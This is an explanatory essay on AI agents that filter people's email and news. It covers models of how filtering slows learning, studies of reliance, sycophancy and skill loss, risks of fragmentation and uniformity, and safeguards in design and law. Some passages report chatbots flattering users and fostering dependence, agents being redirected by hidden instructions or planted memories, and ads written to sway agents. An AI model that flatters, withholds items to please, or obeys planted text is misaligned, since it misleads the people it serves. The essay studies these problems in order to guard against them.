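- M is the agent's model of those values.
- E is the environment, meaning the values that would serve the user best in present conditions.

Leaving out the influence of friends and random changes of mind, the positions move like this:

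rate of change of V = α × (M − V) + w × (E − V)

rate of change of M = λ × (V − M)

Here α is the strength with which the agent pulls the user toward its model of them, w is the speed at which the user learns from the world, and λ is the speed at which the agent updates its model. If the environment moves at a steady speed v, the user ends up following it at a fixed distance:

lag = v × (α + λ) ÷ (λ × w)

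Appendix B.3 of the paper adds what it calls epistemic filtering. The user now learns from a blend of the real environment and the agent's model:

perceived E = (1 − φ) × E + φ × M

The coefficient φ runs from 0, where the user sees the world directly, up to but not including 1, where they would see only the agent's model of them. Replacing E with the perceived E in the first equation and regrouping the terms gives

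rate of change of V = (α + φw) × (M − V) + w × (1 − φ) × (E − V)

Filtering therefore harms the user twice over. It strengthens the pull toward the agent's model from α to α + φw, and it slows learning from the world from w to w(1 − φ). Putting these new values into the formula for the lag gives

lag = v × (α + φw + λ) ÷ (λ × w × (1 − φ))

The paper's simulations use α = 0.1, λ = 0.1 and w = 0.05 by default. With those values, dividing the lag by v gives how many time steps a single user is behind the world.

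| Situation | Steps behind the world |
|---|---|
| No influence from an agent (α = 0, φ = 0) | 20 |
| Agent without filtering (φ = 0) | 40 |
| Half filtered (φ = 0.5) | 90 |
| Nine-tenths filtered (φ = 0.9) | 490 |

The user would have trouble noticing how far behind the world they had fallen. According to the equation for M, the distance between the user and the agent's model settles at v ÷ λ, which is 10 steps here whatever the value of φ. In the model, people decide how much to use the agent by how closely it matches them, so someone 490 steps behind the world relies on it as heavily as someone 40 steps behind. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap.

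A simplified case, which is not in the paper, isolates the effect of filtering. Suppose the agent's model mirrors Ruth's present views perfectly at every moment, so that M = V and nothing pulls her toward her past. The agent supplies a share f of what she learns from, and that share only reflects her own views back to her. The equation shrinks to

rate of change of V = w × (1 − f) × (E − V)

Her learning slows by the factor 1 − f. To keep pace with a world moving at speed v, she needs w × (1 − f) × lag to equal v, so

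lag = v ÷ (w × (1 − f))

At f = 0.9, she lags ten times as far behind as she would with no agent. If she would otherwise be two weeks behind events in her town, she is 20 weeks behind. Her twin is already perfect, so improving it wouldn't reduce the lag.

Only the part of the briefing that echoes Ruth counts towards f, not all the news she gets through the agent. An accurate item about the council's budget doesn't count, because it teaches her something about the world even though the agent chose it. No one has measured the echoing part in a real product, and it may be small. It would grow if the agent kept dropping subjects she had once skipped.

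The model also assumes that people are better off following any change in their environment. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that it can't distinguish healthy change from harmful change, such as the erosion of human rights, and that staying anchored in older values may sometimes protect people. This objection matters less for facts such as current rents, because nobody benefits from having figures that are 20 weeks out of date.

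### Reliance and flattery in chatbot conversations

Researchers have looked for dependence in ordinary conversations with chatbots, but no comparable study has followed people who use filtering agents. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. To protect users' privacy, Claude models rated the conversations and summarised the patterns. The researchers looked for what they call disempowerment potential, the risk that a conversation leads someone to form false beliefs, make value judgements that aren't really their own, or act in ways that don't fit their values.

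Severe cases were rare. The most common type, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Signs that someone had adopted a distorted belief appeared in 0.048%. Signs that someone had acted against their own values appeared in 0.018%, typically when they had sent a message the AI drafted and later regretted it. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle carried at least a moderate risk of some kind, compared with under 1% of those on software.

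The models also rated attachment and reliance. On the reliance scale, habitual checking or discomfort without the AI counted as mild, and being unable to get through the day without it counted as severe. In a set of 3,850 conversations with moderate or severe reliance, many people consulted Claude compulsively. Some worried about running out of messages, and some asked whether to shower or eat first. Conversations with more signs of reliance also tended to have a higher risk of disempowerment.

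In a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate, those with a moderate or severe risk got a thumbs-up more often than average. These riskier conversations also made up a larger share of the set in late 2025 than in late 2024. Sharma and colleagues can't say why, and the kind of users who rate conversations may have changed.

Anthropic, where two of the four researchers worked, deserves credit for publishing unflattering results about its own product. But the study examined each conversation separately, while dependence builds up over months, and it could detect regret only if the user came back and expressed it. A filter's users would be even harder to study this way, because someone who reads the briefing every morning and never questions it leaves no conversation to analyse.

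The high ratings fit with research on sycophancy, or excessive agreement with users or flattery of them. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 AI models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. In their most realistic experiment, 800 Americans each discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that was either sycophantic or not. Those who talked to the sycophantic one felt about 25% more in the right and were about 10% less willing to apologise or make amends. They also trusted it more and were more inclined to use it again. An earlier version of the paper (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports that they rated its answers 9% higher. In another experiment, the effects were much the same whether people believed the advice came from an AI or a human.

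The word "dependence" in the title goes further than the evidence, which is what people said they would do after a single conversation. The experiments show why someone might return to a flattering chatbot, but they don't show anyone forming the habit.

A filter can flatter its user by what it leaves out. Suppose Ruth quarrels with her sister, who sends a long email that is half accusation and half apology. A summary that keeps only the accusations would confirm Ruth's belief that she was right to be angry. She might rate the agent highly that morning, even though its summary would have kept her from reconciling with her sister.

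### Skills that fade without practice

If Ruth's agent disappeared, her ability to manage would depend partly on skills she had stopped using. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,222 people for three randomised experiments, reported in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*. In each experiment, one group worked through a series of problems with GPT-5 available in a sidebar, and a control group did so without it. The researchers then removed the AI without warning, and everyone did three more problems alone.

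| Problems | People analysed | Solved alone, after using AI | Solved alone, control group | Skipped, after using AI | Skipped, control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, improved design | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% (difference not significant) |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first result is probably too large. Liu and colleagues excluded people who couldn't solve basic problems, but weak participants in the AI group could pass by copying the AI's answers. In the second experiment, participants took a test before anyone had the AI, and the gap in problems solved shrank from 17 percentage points to 6.

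How people used the AI also seemed to matter. In the second experiment, 61% of AI users mainly asked for answers, and they later solved 65% of the problems without the AI. Those who asked for hints or explanations solved 76%, about the same as the control group. People chose how to use the AI, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, though their scores beforehand were similar.

*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and Fu, 2026) found a similar pattern with logic puzzles. The researchers varied the cost of asking an AI for help, and people asked more often when the cost was lower. Those who asked did worse once the help was gone, and their scores with the AI overstated what they could do alone. Again, people chose whether to ask, so weaker solvers may have asked more. When the researchers used a statistical model to separate initial ability from later change,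 they found that people who did more of their own reasoning improved more.

Liu's sessions lasted about 15 minutes and the test followed immediately, so the experiments can't show whether the loss lasts a day or accumulates. Some participants may simply have resented losing their helper, and nobody was paid for correct answers. None of the problems involved sorting mail or judging news. The reading experiment comes closest, since finding the two-year lease near the end of the landlord's email takes the same patience as a comprehension test.

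Losing a skill isn't always worth worrying about. Sharma and colleagues give the example of someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS. They argue that losing a skill disempowers people only if they need it to see the world accurately, to judge by their own values or to act on them. By that standard, Ruth can safely forget how to sort newsletters. She has more reason to keep practicing how to spot a one-sided set of reports, because she needs that skill to judge the agent.

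### When delegation is reasonable

People relied on others to filter their information long before software could do it. A newspaper editor throws away most of the day's news, and a secretary opens the post and decides which callers get through. Patients let doctors tell them which test results matter. Checking all this personally would leave little time for anything else.

Suppose Ruth would otherwise spend 20 seconds on each of the 200 items that arrive every day, or about 67 minutes in total. If the briefing takes her seven minutes, the agent saves her an hour a day, or 365 hours a year. At the error rates assumed earlier, it also withholds 73 items a year that matter, which is one for every five hours saved. She still benefits overall as long as missing such an item causes her less than five hours' worth of trouble on average.

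Most omissions would cost Ruth far less, since another parent would probably mention that school was ending early. A few would cost much more. If her rent is $1,500 a month, the offer to waive a 4% increase for two years was worth $1,440. But Ruth would also miss things if she skimmed 200 items a day while tired, so the agent's omissions should be compared with her own. Nobody has published that comparison for the agents on sale in late 2026.

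Saving time isn't enough to make reliance on a filter reasonable. Sharma and colleagues point out that doctors have considerable power over patients because they control access to medicines and shape what patients understand about their own health. Medicine deals with this by training doctors in ethics and expecting them to act in their patients' interest and respect their choices. The same reasoning suggests four conditions for relying on anyone who filters information.

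| Condition | A good secretary | A filtering agent in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The user can learn how often it makes mistakes | Callers who couldn't get through complain to the boss | The user sees what it passes on but seldom what it withholds |
| It has strong reasons to serve the user | The boss hires, pays and can dismiss the secretary | The operator may also serve advertisers, sponsors or an employer |
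| Some mistakes come to light another way | The letters are still in the drawer | Emails stay in the mailbox, but nobody keeps a pile of the articles and posts it skipped |
| The user can leave without losing much | A successor takes over the files | The user model may stay behind, and dots don't even let users delete a single memory |

For everyday email, the agents come fairly close to meeting these conditions. The original messages stay where they were, and a landlord who gets no answer can call. Siegler's decision to stop reading his inbox is therefore defensible, as long as the people who matter most to him have another way to reach him.

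The case is weaker for news. Rival papers are quick to point out what an editor left out, but nobody else reads Ruth's briefing. If the agent leaves out a story about the council, no one will call her about it, as someone might about an unanswered message. If she is wrong about the budget, she may never find out. She could still let the agent handle her newsletters and spend ten minutes of the hour it saves reading the local paper herself.

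## What happens when most people use a filter

If Ruth is the only teacher at her school with a filtering agent, her colleagues can tell her what it left out. They will be less help once they all have agents too, especially if those agents are similar to hers. Some writers predict fragmentation, in which agents select and word the news so differently that people no longer share an account of events. Others predict uniformity, in which a few AI models select and summarise the news for everyone, so people hear much the same account and miss the same things.

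These predictions make different assumptions about who controls the agents. Fragmentation requires agents that adapt closely to each person, either because users want this or because companies profit from holding each user's attention. Agents would become uniform if the training and instructions of a few developers influenced them more than anything they knew about their users. LeCun proposes many different assistants to counter uniformity, but this could make fragmentation worse.

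### Twenty teachers and 100 stories

Suppose 100 local stories appear in a day, and each of the 20 teachers at Ruth's school has an agent that passes on five. At one extreme, each agent picks its five at random, independently of the others. At the other, all the agents pick the same five.

| | Independent picks | Same picks |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that Ruth and a given colleague have a story in common | 23% | 100% |
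| Stories that reach at least one teacher | About 64 | 5 |

With independent picks, the teachers have little shared news to discuss, but between them they know far more about the town.

They can also correct one another's filters. Suppose a story matters to all 20, and each agent has a 5% chance of withholding it. If the agents make mistakes independently, the chance that all 20 withhold it is practically zero, so Ruth will probably hear about it in the staff room. If they all run the same model and make the same mistakes, there is a 5% chance that nobody at the school hears about it.

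Real agents could combine the two patterns. *Quantifying the Potential to Escape Filter Bubbles* (2025) cites research that separates how narrow each person's feed is from how much people's feeds resemble one another. Ruth could get council news and a colleague could get football, but both agents could use the same even tone and rely on the same sources.

### Private Truman Shows

In *AI Will Turn Our Lives into The Truman Show*, a December 2024 opinion article in Scientific American, the biologists Carl Bergstrom and Brandon Ogbunu predict extreme fragmentation. The title refers to a 1998 film about a man who doesn't know that his whole life is staged for television. They expect companies to put a personalised AI between each user and the internet to find information and repackage it for that person's tastes and knowledge. A language model can write two articles as easily as one, so a company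 would not need to show two people the same text. In their example, a fan of Ohio State's football team receives articles and podcasts made for nobody else, including conspiracy theories about a rival team. The fan then no longer shares a picture of the sport with anyone, even other Ohio State fans.

They expect companies to use these agents to sell things and hold people's attention. But they say that even in the best case, where the agents served only their users, everyone would end up in a private bubble. This is a problem for Kapoor and colleagues' agent advocates, because making an agent loyal to Ruth doesn't give her anything in common with her neighbours.

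The article is a warning and contains no measurements. The agents on sale in late 2026 mostly summarise material that other people can also find, so two readers who disagree can often go back to the same report. Readers would lose that option if agents began to write the news themselves.

### Filter Babel

In *Filter Babel* (2026), Microsoft researcher Advait Sarkar presents a thought experiment about a future in which AI privately generates everything a person reads and watches. The title combines the filter bubble with the biblical Tower of Babel, whose builders could no longer work together after God confused their language.

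Maya wakes to a personalized briefing and reads about a novelist the system invented just for her. At lunch, a colleague mentions a documentary about the 1996 Everest disaster. Maya has seen one too, but hers was a personalized version, and she doesn't ask whether they saw the same film. She turns down a dinner invitation because she has nothing to talk about that anyone else would have seen.

Her work inbox holds 14 messages. The senders' agents drafted them, and her own agent rewrote them in the direct, positive, slightly formal style she likes. She can't remember the last time an email surprised her. Other agents will rewrite her replies in the style each recipient prefers.

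Rewriting at both ends is the most realistic part of the story, since agents already draft replies and summarise incoming mail. It also makes it harder for Ruth to check what her landlord said. Today, if her agent shortens a message he typed, she can open his email and read his words. If his agent wrote the email from a brief instruction, the email itself is already an interpretation of that instruction. Losses also accumulate with each rewrite. If each agent keeps 90% of the reservations in a message, 81% remain after both have rewritten it, and neither person knows which ones disappeared.

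Sarkar argues more broadly that people understand each other partly because shared experiences give words their associations. If nobody shares Maya's experiences, her words may come to mean things that only she knows. Sarkar compares this to what the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein called a private language, one whose words refer to things only the speaker can know. Wittgenstein argued that such a language is impossible. Sarkar replies that AI translators could make private languages appear to work by converting each person's words into the other's. People would then converse smoothly while understanding each other less and less.

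That conclusion greatly overstates what filtering alone would do. People learn most words from family, work and objects that everyone can see, and practical consequences expose many misunderstandings. If Ruth and her landlord mean different things by "Friday", they will soon find out. Misunderstandings could last longer on matters such as what counts as a fair rent or a rude message, where nothing forces a correction.

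Sarkar proposes a test in which researchers would pair people who had used personalised media for a long time, let AI mediate their conversations, and check whether they drew different conclusions while both reported that they understood each other. Nobody has run this test yet.

Sarkar doesn't want everyone to read the same things, because people need private experiences to become individuals with something to contribute. Sarkar does suggest that AI systems should sometimes generate the same item for many users, and that platforms should measure how much of a person's information other people also see. People who see the same item may still understand it differently, as Sarkar concedes.

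### What older filter bubbles showed

Worries about fragmentation are older than language models. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *The Law of Group Polarization* (2002) that people who discuss an issue with others who lean the same way tend to become more extreme. In 2011, the activist Eli Pariser popularised the term "filter bubble" for personalised feeds that limit the views a person encounters. *Change Your Perspective, Widen Your Worldview!* (2025) quotes a later, measurable definition of a filter bubble as a fall over time in the diversity of what a system recommends to a user.

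Later studies found smaller effects than these warnings suggested. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Recommendation-Network Co-evolution in Social Platforms* (2025) summarises several of them. In 2015, Bakshy, Messing and Adamic, who worked for Facebook, found that its ranking reduced exposure to opposing political content by 5% to 8%, and concluded that users' own choices mattered more. In 2016, Flaxman and colleagues found that reaching news through search engines and social media was associated with greater political segregation, but also with more exposure to opposing views for some readers. *The echo chamber is overstated* (2018), a survey of British internet users by Elizabeth Dubois and Grant Blank, found that people who follow politics and use varied media tend to avoid echo chambers.

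Studies like these can't easily separate the software's effects from what its users would have chosen anyway. The later reranking experiments could, because they assigned feeds at random, and the effects of reranking on political feeling were also small.

This is good evidence against the strongest claims about social media feeds, but it may not apply to filtering agents. Facebook's ranking left people free to scroll further or get their news elsewhere, while Ruth's agent filters all her sources. People on Facebook also saw opposing views because friends and relatives posted them, but if Ruth never opens her uncle's political posts, her agent can remove them all.

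The finding about users' own choices is also less reassuring when an agent learns from those choices. A person who skips opposing articles still sees their headlines, but the agent removes those too. But unlike a feed that ranks by clicks, an agent can follow an instruction to include the best opposing argument on every issue.

### Evidence for uniformity

Most of the evidence for uniformity concerns writing. *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (2025), a review, reports that text from language models varies less in style and vocabulary, and that people who brainstorm with them produce a less varied set of ideas. It concludes that the documented harms currently outweigh the evidence that models foster diversity.

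*Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) extends the concern to what people know. Some scholars use the term "knowledge collapse" for a gradual narrowing of the information available. The information that remains easy to find also affects which issues the public considers important. For example, if most agents rank budget stories below crime stories, people may come to see crime as their town's main problem even when every report they read is accurate.

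People could reach this outcome by each making a sensible choice. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026) cites Kleinberg and Raghavan's finding that relying on the same algorithm can benefit each person while leaving society worse off. All 20 teachers might reasonably choose the most accurate agent on the market, and then nobody at the school would be likely to notice the agent's mistakes.

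Personalisation could preserve some variety, but probably not much if agents' models of their users are as generic as the twins in Peng and colleagues' study. No one has published a comparison of the briefings these agents give real users, so the amount of overlap is unknown.

### How news outlets might respond

Both predictions treat the supply of news as fixed, but outlets can change what they publish when readers turn to AI. Liu and Zhu (2026) study this with a game-theoretic model in *AI Information Synthesis and Content Polarization*. They find that AI can make the outlets' own content more polarized even in the optimistic case, where it combines many sources into a balanced account.

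The model has readers and a fixed number of competing outlets. Readers want information about an event to make a decision. Some facts matter to all of them in the same way, such as the size of a cut to the school budget. Other aspects matter more to some readers than to others, such as the effect on parents or on local businesses. The model places readers' tastes around a circle. Each outlet picks a point on the circle to aim at and divides its limited capacity between the common facts and coverage for that taste. The outlet then sets a price for each reader. Each reader chooses one outlet or a free AI.

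The value of each source to a reader is

value of an outlet = k × (g × √x + √(1 − x) × cos d)

value of the AI = k × α × √(2 × (g² + 1))

- x is the share of its capacity that the outlet spends on common facts.
- d is the angle on the circle between the reader's taste and the outlet's target.
- g is the importance of common facts to readers, relative to matters of taste.
- α is the AI's reliability, the probability that it recovers the truth.
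- k is a constant that scales both values.

An outlet can charge a reader only the amount by which it beats that reader's next-best option. A weak AI changes nothing because it is not any reader's next-best option. A somewhat better one forces outlets to cut prices, starting with the readers they suit best, who had been paying the most. Above a second quality threshold, some readers switch to the AI.

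The readers who leave first are those whose tastes fit no outlet well. They were also the outlets' main reason to report common facts, because taste-specific coverage was worth less to them. If D is the distance from an outlet to the furthest reader it still serves, its best choice is

x = g²D² ÷ (g²D² + sin²D)

As D shrinks, so does x. Setting g to 1 gives these results:

| | Two outlets | Four outlets |
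|---|---|---|
| Capacity spent on common facts without AI | 71% | 55% |
| AI reliability above which outlets cut prices | 0.15 | 0.37 |
| AI reliability above which readers leave | 0.42 | 0.61 |
| Readers who stay with outlets when AI reliability is 0.65 | 37% | 74% |
| Capacity spent on common facts when AI reliability is 0.65 | 53% | 53% |

The effect is large with two outlets but small with four, which already specialised heavily before AI arrived. With these values, the share spent on common facts can't fall below 50%. "Polarized" here means only that the outlets devote more of their coverage to the same targets, not that they move to more extreme positions.

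In an extension of their model, Liu and Zhu let the AI tailor its answer to each reader, as a filtering agent would. The mechanism stays the same, but the personalised AI has the same effect as an ordinary one whose reliability is divided by √2. With four outlets, it would need a reliability of about 0.86 before anyone left. This doesn't show that personalisation makes agents less useful in practice, because Liu and Zhu add noise when the AI tailors its answer, and readers in the model can absorb the full, untailored answer without effort. Ruth uses a filter because she can't read everything, so personalisation is much more useful to her than it is to readers in the model.

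In another extension, the AI gets its common facts from the outlets. The outlets then have a further reason to publish fewer common facts, because doing so weakens the AI, which competes with them. This can happen before any reader has left.

Liu and Zhu also find that readers' opinions of an event become less correlated once some readers use AI. That result assumes that each reader's AI makes independent errors, as under fragmentation. If everyone's AI gave the same wrong answer, their opinions could become more alike.

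The model leaves out much of what might matter in a real market. In it, each reader uses a single source, outlets can charge every reader a different price, and no outlet closes. The AI has no owner with interests of its own and pays nothing for the reporting.

Early data fits part of the mechanism. Liu and Zhu cite figures from Piano, which sells subscription software to publishers, showing that search traffic to hundreds of publishers' sites fell 36% in 2025 while their total audience fell only 9%. Revenue from new subscriptions per remaining search visitor rose 31%. These figures suggest that casual readers left first, as in the model, but they don't show that outlets now report fewer common facts.

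### Publishers lose contact with their readers

Publishers turned to email newsletters because social media algorithms had made it harder to reach followers. Werdmuller (2026), in *The AI-driven newsletter apocalypse is coming*, describes email as theoretically the last way to reach subscribers without an intermediary, and expects AI in the inbox to end that. The *Columbia Journalism Review* article *AI Agents Are Coming for News. Can Publishers Reclaim Control?* explains that when an agent reads an article for someone, the publisher has little control over the summary and can't see who received it or what they did next. A local paper might conclude that nobody cares about the council even though hundreds of people read about it in briefings from their agents.

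The decline in newsletter reading is modest so far. Press Gazette's *Experts bullish on newsletters even if 'gold-rush' phase is over* cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that the share of newsletters opened fell from 34% to 33% in a year, and the share in which anyone clicked a link fell from 6.75% to 4.5%. These declines could mean that people are reading summaries instead, or just that they receive too many newsletters.

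Newsroom America's *Newsletter Boom Under Scrutiny as Substack and Beehiiv Face Doubts* (2026) reports that AI bots made hundreds of millions of requests in 30 days for material hosted by Beehiiv, a newsletter company, but produced only 58,000 visits. Many of those bots may have been collecting training data rather than reading for anyone. Beehiiv's chief executive says open rates on its platform have been steady.

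Werdmuller wants publishers to build their audiences on open social networks instead of competing for a good ranking in AI inboxes. This would free them from a platform's algorithm but not from the reader's own agent, which can filter an open network as easily as an inbox.

### Writing for agents

Axios, an American news company, has begun to sell its reporting in a form made for agents. *Axios preps new Axios Direct feeds for AI models, agents* (Peterson, 2026) reports that the company announced Axios Direct in September 2026 and aimed it first at investment firms that would act on the information. According to *Axios and Every test publishing for AI agents* (Abu-Fadel, 2026), the first feed gives subscribers' agents access to reporting on mergers and acquisitions. Axios plans a second feed for companies that train their own models and a third for individual subscribers' agents.

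The feeds put structured data ahead of storytelling. An agent can use a company's name, a price and a date more easily than an anecdote, which it would probably cut. Axios still publishes ordinary articles, and its chief operating officer, Allison Murphy, describes AI as a tool for reaching the audience, not as the audience. But if agents become the main route to readers, reporters will have less reason to write the parts that agents discard. A story about a school closure might include the date and budget figure but leave out a parent's explanation of what the closure means.

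Other publishers are making separate versions for people and machines. According to Marketing Brew's *Some companies are using ads to influence AI agents*, *Time* sends about 70 approved agents and bots to simplified text pages, some of which begin with an advertisement written for the agent. One of these advertisements gives facts about Ally, a bank, and marks where the advertisement ends. A person who relies on the agent never sees the advertisement or its label, but the advertisement may affect what the agent says about banks.

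Axios Direct also suggests a way to avoid Liu and Zhu's result, in which outlets neglect common facts because a free AI supplies them. If agents paid for those facts, outlets would have a reason to keep gathering them. Axios can charge $2,499 a year for full access to the underlying subscription because investors make money from news of a merger. Few people would pay nearly that much for news of a town council. If Ruth's local paper closed, even an agent that modeled her well would have no independent reports on the school budget to choose from.

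## Safeguards in design and law

No safeguard can make up for a newspaper that has closed, but many other failures are easier to tackle. Better design could help Ruth see what her agent gets wrong, and laws could change the incentives of operators and platforms. Researchers have tested few of the design ideas on a working filter, so most of the evidence comes from experiments on something similar.

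### A profile the user can read and change

An agent that misreads its user keeps choosing the wrong items until someone corrects it. Ruth could correct it herself if the operator kept her user model as a page or two of plain sentences, showed where each one came from, and let her change or delete it. She could replace "dislikes football" with "no match reports, but tell me about road closures". She could also spot a line that a company's "Summarize with AI" button had planted, and take the page with her to another operator.

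Peng's team found that a profile this short can work, but it is less clear that people would keep it up to date. Hagar (2026), in *From Benchmarks to Behaviors*, points to research showing that users of commercial AI systems often don't edit the memories these systems keep, and often don't know how much the systems store.

The page gives false reassurance if the agent also relies on something else, such as old chats or habits it learned in fine-tuning. Ruth can test this by deleting only the note about her heart and checking the next few briefings. If articles about heart disease keep coming, the agent may be using more than the page.

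### A log of withheld items, and samples from it

A log could reveal omissions by listing each withheld item with its sender, its headline, the agent's reason for withholding it and a link to the original. Ordinary software should write the log as it fetches the mail, because a language model that overlooks an email may also leave it out of the log. Ruth's briefing about teaching jobs lacked a count of the reports on each side. The log could also supply that count, although a model would still have to judge which side each report took.

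Goyal and colleagues offer some indirect support, since their participants valued being able to check and repair a feed. But Ruth's log would grow by about 186 items a day, and research on automation complacency suggests she would soon stop opening it. The log also couldn't list anything that never reached the agent, such as emails her school had excluded. And anyone who broke into her account could use it as an index of her private life.

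Checking a random sample takes less work than reviewing everything the agent withholds. Each week the software randomly selects a few withheld items, and Ruth marks any she would have wanted. The agent shouldn't choose the sample, because it might pick only items it already rated as borderline.

One person can learn little by checking a sample when only one withheld item in 932 matters, but many users could pool their results. If 10,000 users like Ruth each checked five items a week, they would find about 54 that mattered among the 50,000 checked, enough to estimate the rate to within about 30% after one week. Each user would send the operator only a yes or no for each item, not the item itself. An operator could publish the rate for every new model, and an outside body could confirm that the items were chosen at random.

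The figure would still be too low if people judged items by their headlines. Ruth could draw the landlord's email in the lottery and again miss the offer of a two-year lease, because it is near the end of the email.

### Direct routes to the source

When an agent gets the facts or the tone wrong, Ruth needs the original words. A link provides them, but few people click, so a short quotation under each summary would probably help more. If the landlord's own sentence appeared under "the landlord would like an answer by Friday", Ruth would see that he was furious. The shopping experiment by Wang and colleagues suggests that original words can help even after a summary. But a quotation can be selective too, and it doesn't help when the agent withholds an item entirely.

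Some messages should bypass the agent. Ruth could set an ordinary mail rule that sends everything from her son's school, her landlord and her union straight to her phone. No model screens those messages, so a hidden instruction in another email can't block them. The rule covers only senders she thought of in advance, so it would miss a message the school secretary sent from a personal address.

### A second agent

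Ruth could also read briefings from two agents, which helps to the extent that they make different mistakes. Suppose each one withholds 5% of the items that matter to her and passes on 5% of the rest. The chance that both withhold an item that matters is

P(both withhold it) = p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

Here p is each agent's error rate (0.05), and ρ is the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. The results below are for 4 items a day that matter and 196 that don't, with the same correlation for both kinds of error.

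| Correlation between the agents' errors | Items that matter and that both withhold, per year | Unwanted items in the two briefings, per day |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | About 4 | 19 |
| 0.5 | 38 | 14 |
| 1 | 73 | 10 |

Two agents built on the same model are likely to make many of the same mistakes. They learned what counts as urgent from the same training, they may miss the same paragraph near the end of a long email, and a hidden instruction that fools one will probably fool the other. Agents from different brands may still use the same model, because small companies build agents on models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

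Agents from different providers can also share errors if they work from the same mistaken profile or if their models learned from similar text. In an experiment by Hagar, six models answered the same election questions from the same ten articles. Anthropic's models cited between 6.4 and 7.3 of the articles on average and OpenAI's between 2.6 and 3.1, so a reader who used both would have seen a noticeably different selection. But the first three sources leaned left for all six models. This suggests that errors are partly correlated across providers, but no one has published a correlation for the agents on sale.

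A second agent also means that a second company reads Ruth's mail. She could at least avoid the clutter by having the second agent read only the first agent's log and add at most one item a day to her briefing.

### Testing agents from outside

Ruth can't run controlled experiments on a commercial agent, but researchers can build their own agent and experiment on it. Hagar's framework for this is TRACE (Transparent Research on Agent Contexts and Environments). It uses Pi, an open-source harness, the software that gives a model its instructions, tools and memories. A researcher defines a standard set-up, changes one part of it, and runs each version many times because a model's answers vary. TRACE records everything the model received and did. It can also replace live search with fixed results, so that any difference in the answers comes from the part the researcher changed.

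Hagar used TRACE to test whether a one-sentence memory about a user changes the sources an agent cites. The test used five questions about the 2026 American midterm elections, each with ten fixed articles. Three articles came from left-leaning publishers, three from centrist ones and three from right-leaning ones, and the tenth promoted a false claim or conspiracy theory. Six models answered each question ten times with no memory and ten times with each of nine memories, for a total of 3,000 trials. The model received the memory in a hidden message just before the question, with no instruction about how to use it.

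| What the memory said about the user | Change compared with no memory |
|---|---|
| Likes to read a named publisher | The publisher was among the first three sources in 33 to 39 more answers per 100 |
| Identifies as a Republican | The first three sources shifted right, as if one left-leaning source had given way to a right-leaning one in every fifth answer |
| Identifies as a Democrat | A small shift left, not significant |
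| Distrusts mainstream media and is developing a theory about the election's integrity | A shift right of about the same size as for Republicans, and 6 more answers per 100 cited the false article |
| Works as a professor, or as a real estate broker | No significant change |
| Keeps a houseplant | No detectable change |

The models differed a great deal in how often they cited the false articles. With the memory about distrust, Claude Opus 5.5 cited them in 54% of its answers, up from 24%. OpenAI's three models never cited them. A model can cite an article in order to rebut it, but the citation still puts the article in front of the reader.

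Some of this personalisation is welcome, since a reader who likes a newspaper may be glad to find it near the top. But the user asked an ordinary question and couldn't tell that a stored sentence had changed the sources. Hagar's result also makes planted memories more worrying. Microsoft hadn't measured their effect, but in this experiment a single mild sentence about a publisher changed a third of the answers. A planted note would first have to get past the assistant's defences, which Hagar didn't test.

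TRACE can't show what happens inside a dot or Duet. Commercial products have their own harnesses, and outsiders can only partly see or control the memory system. Their memories also build up over many conversations, so a single sentence might have less effect among hundreds of others, or more if it fits with them. An outside auditor can't see the operator's current instructions or which of Ruth's emails the agent withheld this morning. With the operator's cooperation, an auditor could give the live product two copies of the same inbox that differ only in which letting company is a sponsor, and compare the briefings.

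### Information fiduciaries

An audit can expose a biased filter, but someone must also have a duty not to run one. The best-known proposal for such a duty, *Information Fiduciaries in the Digital Age* (Balkin, 2014), predates today's agents. Jack Balkin, a constitutional scholar at Yale, started from the law of fiduciaries, who look after something valuable for someone else and must put that person's interests first. He argued that the valuable thing can be information. Doctors, lawyers and accountants, for example, may not use what they know about clients against them. An online company that people have to trust with sensitive information could owe them a similar duty, even if it doesn't promise this in its terms of service.

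Part of the proposal's appeal was constitutional. American companies can challenge privacy laws as restrictions on free speech, but a lawyer has no general First Amendment right to reveal a client's secrets. Balkin thought the duties should fit the service and the dependence it creates, so Google's would not be exactly the same as a doctor's. He also took up a suggestion from the legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain that companies could voluntarily accept such duties in return for tax incentives or legal immunities.

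The duty would stop an operator from using the note about Ruth's heart to sell her expensive insurance. It covers sponsored filtering less well, because an operator that hid rival flats from all its users might not need anyone's personal information to do it.

Khan and Pozen (2019), in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries*, warned that the idea would encourage complacency about the power of the big platforms. Lina Khan, who later chaired the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), and David Pozen, a law professor at Columbia, took Facebook as their main example. Their objections, as Khan and Pozen summarise them in *Symposium*, include these:

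- Facebook's directors already owe duties to shareholders, and its paying customers are advertisers, so it would have deeply divided loyalties.
- A doctor needs a patient's secrets in order to treat the patient. Facebook doesn't need to track people across the internet in order to connect them with friends.
- Clients understand the basic terms on which a lawyer works for them, but most of Facebook's users didn't know that it classified their interests and traits.
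- The constitutional advantage is probably an illusion.

They concluded that the harm came mainly from Facebook's business model and its dominance, which a duty of loyalty would leave in place.

Andrew Tuch's *A General Defense of Information Fiduciaries* (2020) defends Balkin's proposal. The proposal's defenders have a good legal answer to the concern about shareholders. Directors must obey the law even when breaking it would be profitable, and investment advisers with shareholders of their own already owe duties to their clients. But a company that depends on advertisers for its income would still have a strong incentive to interpret its duty to users narrowly.

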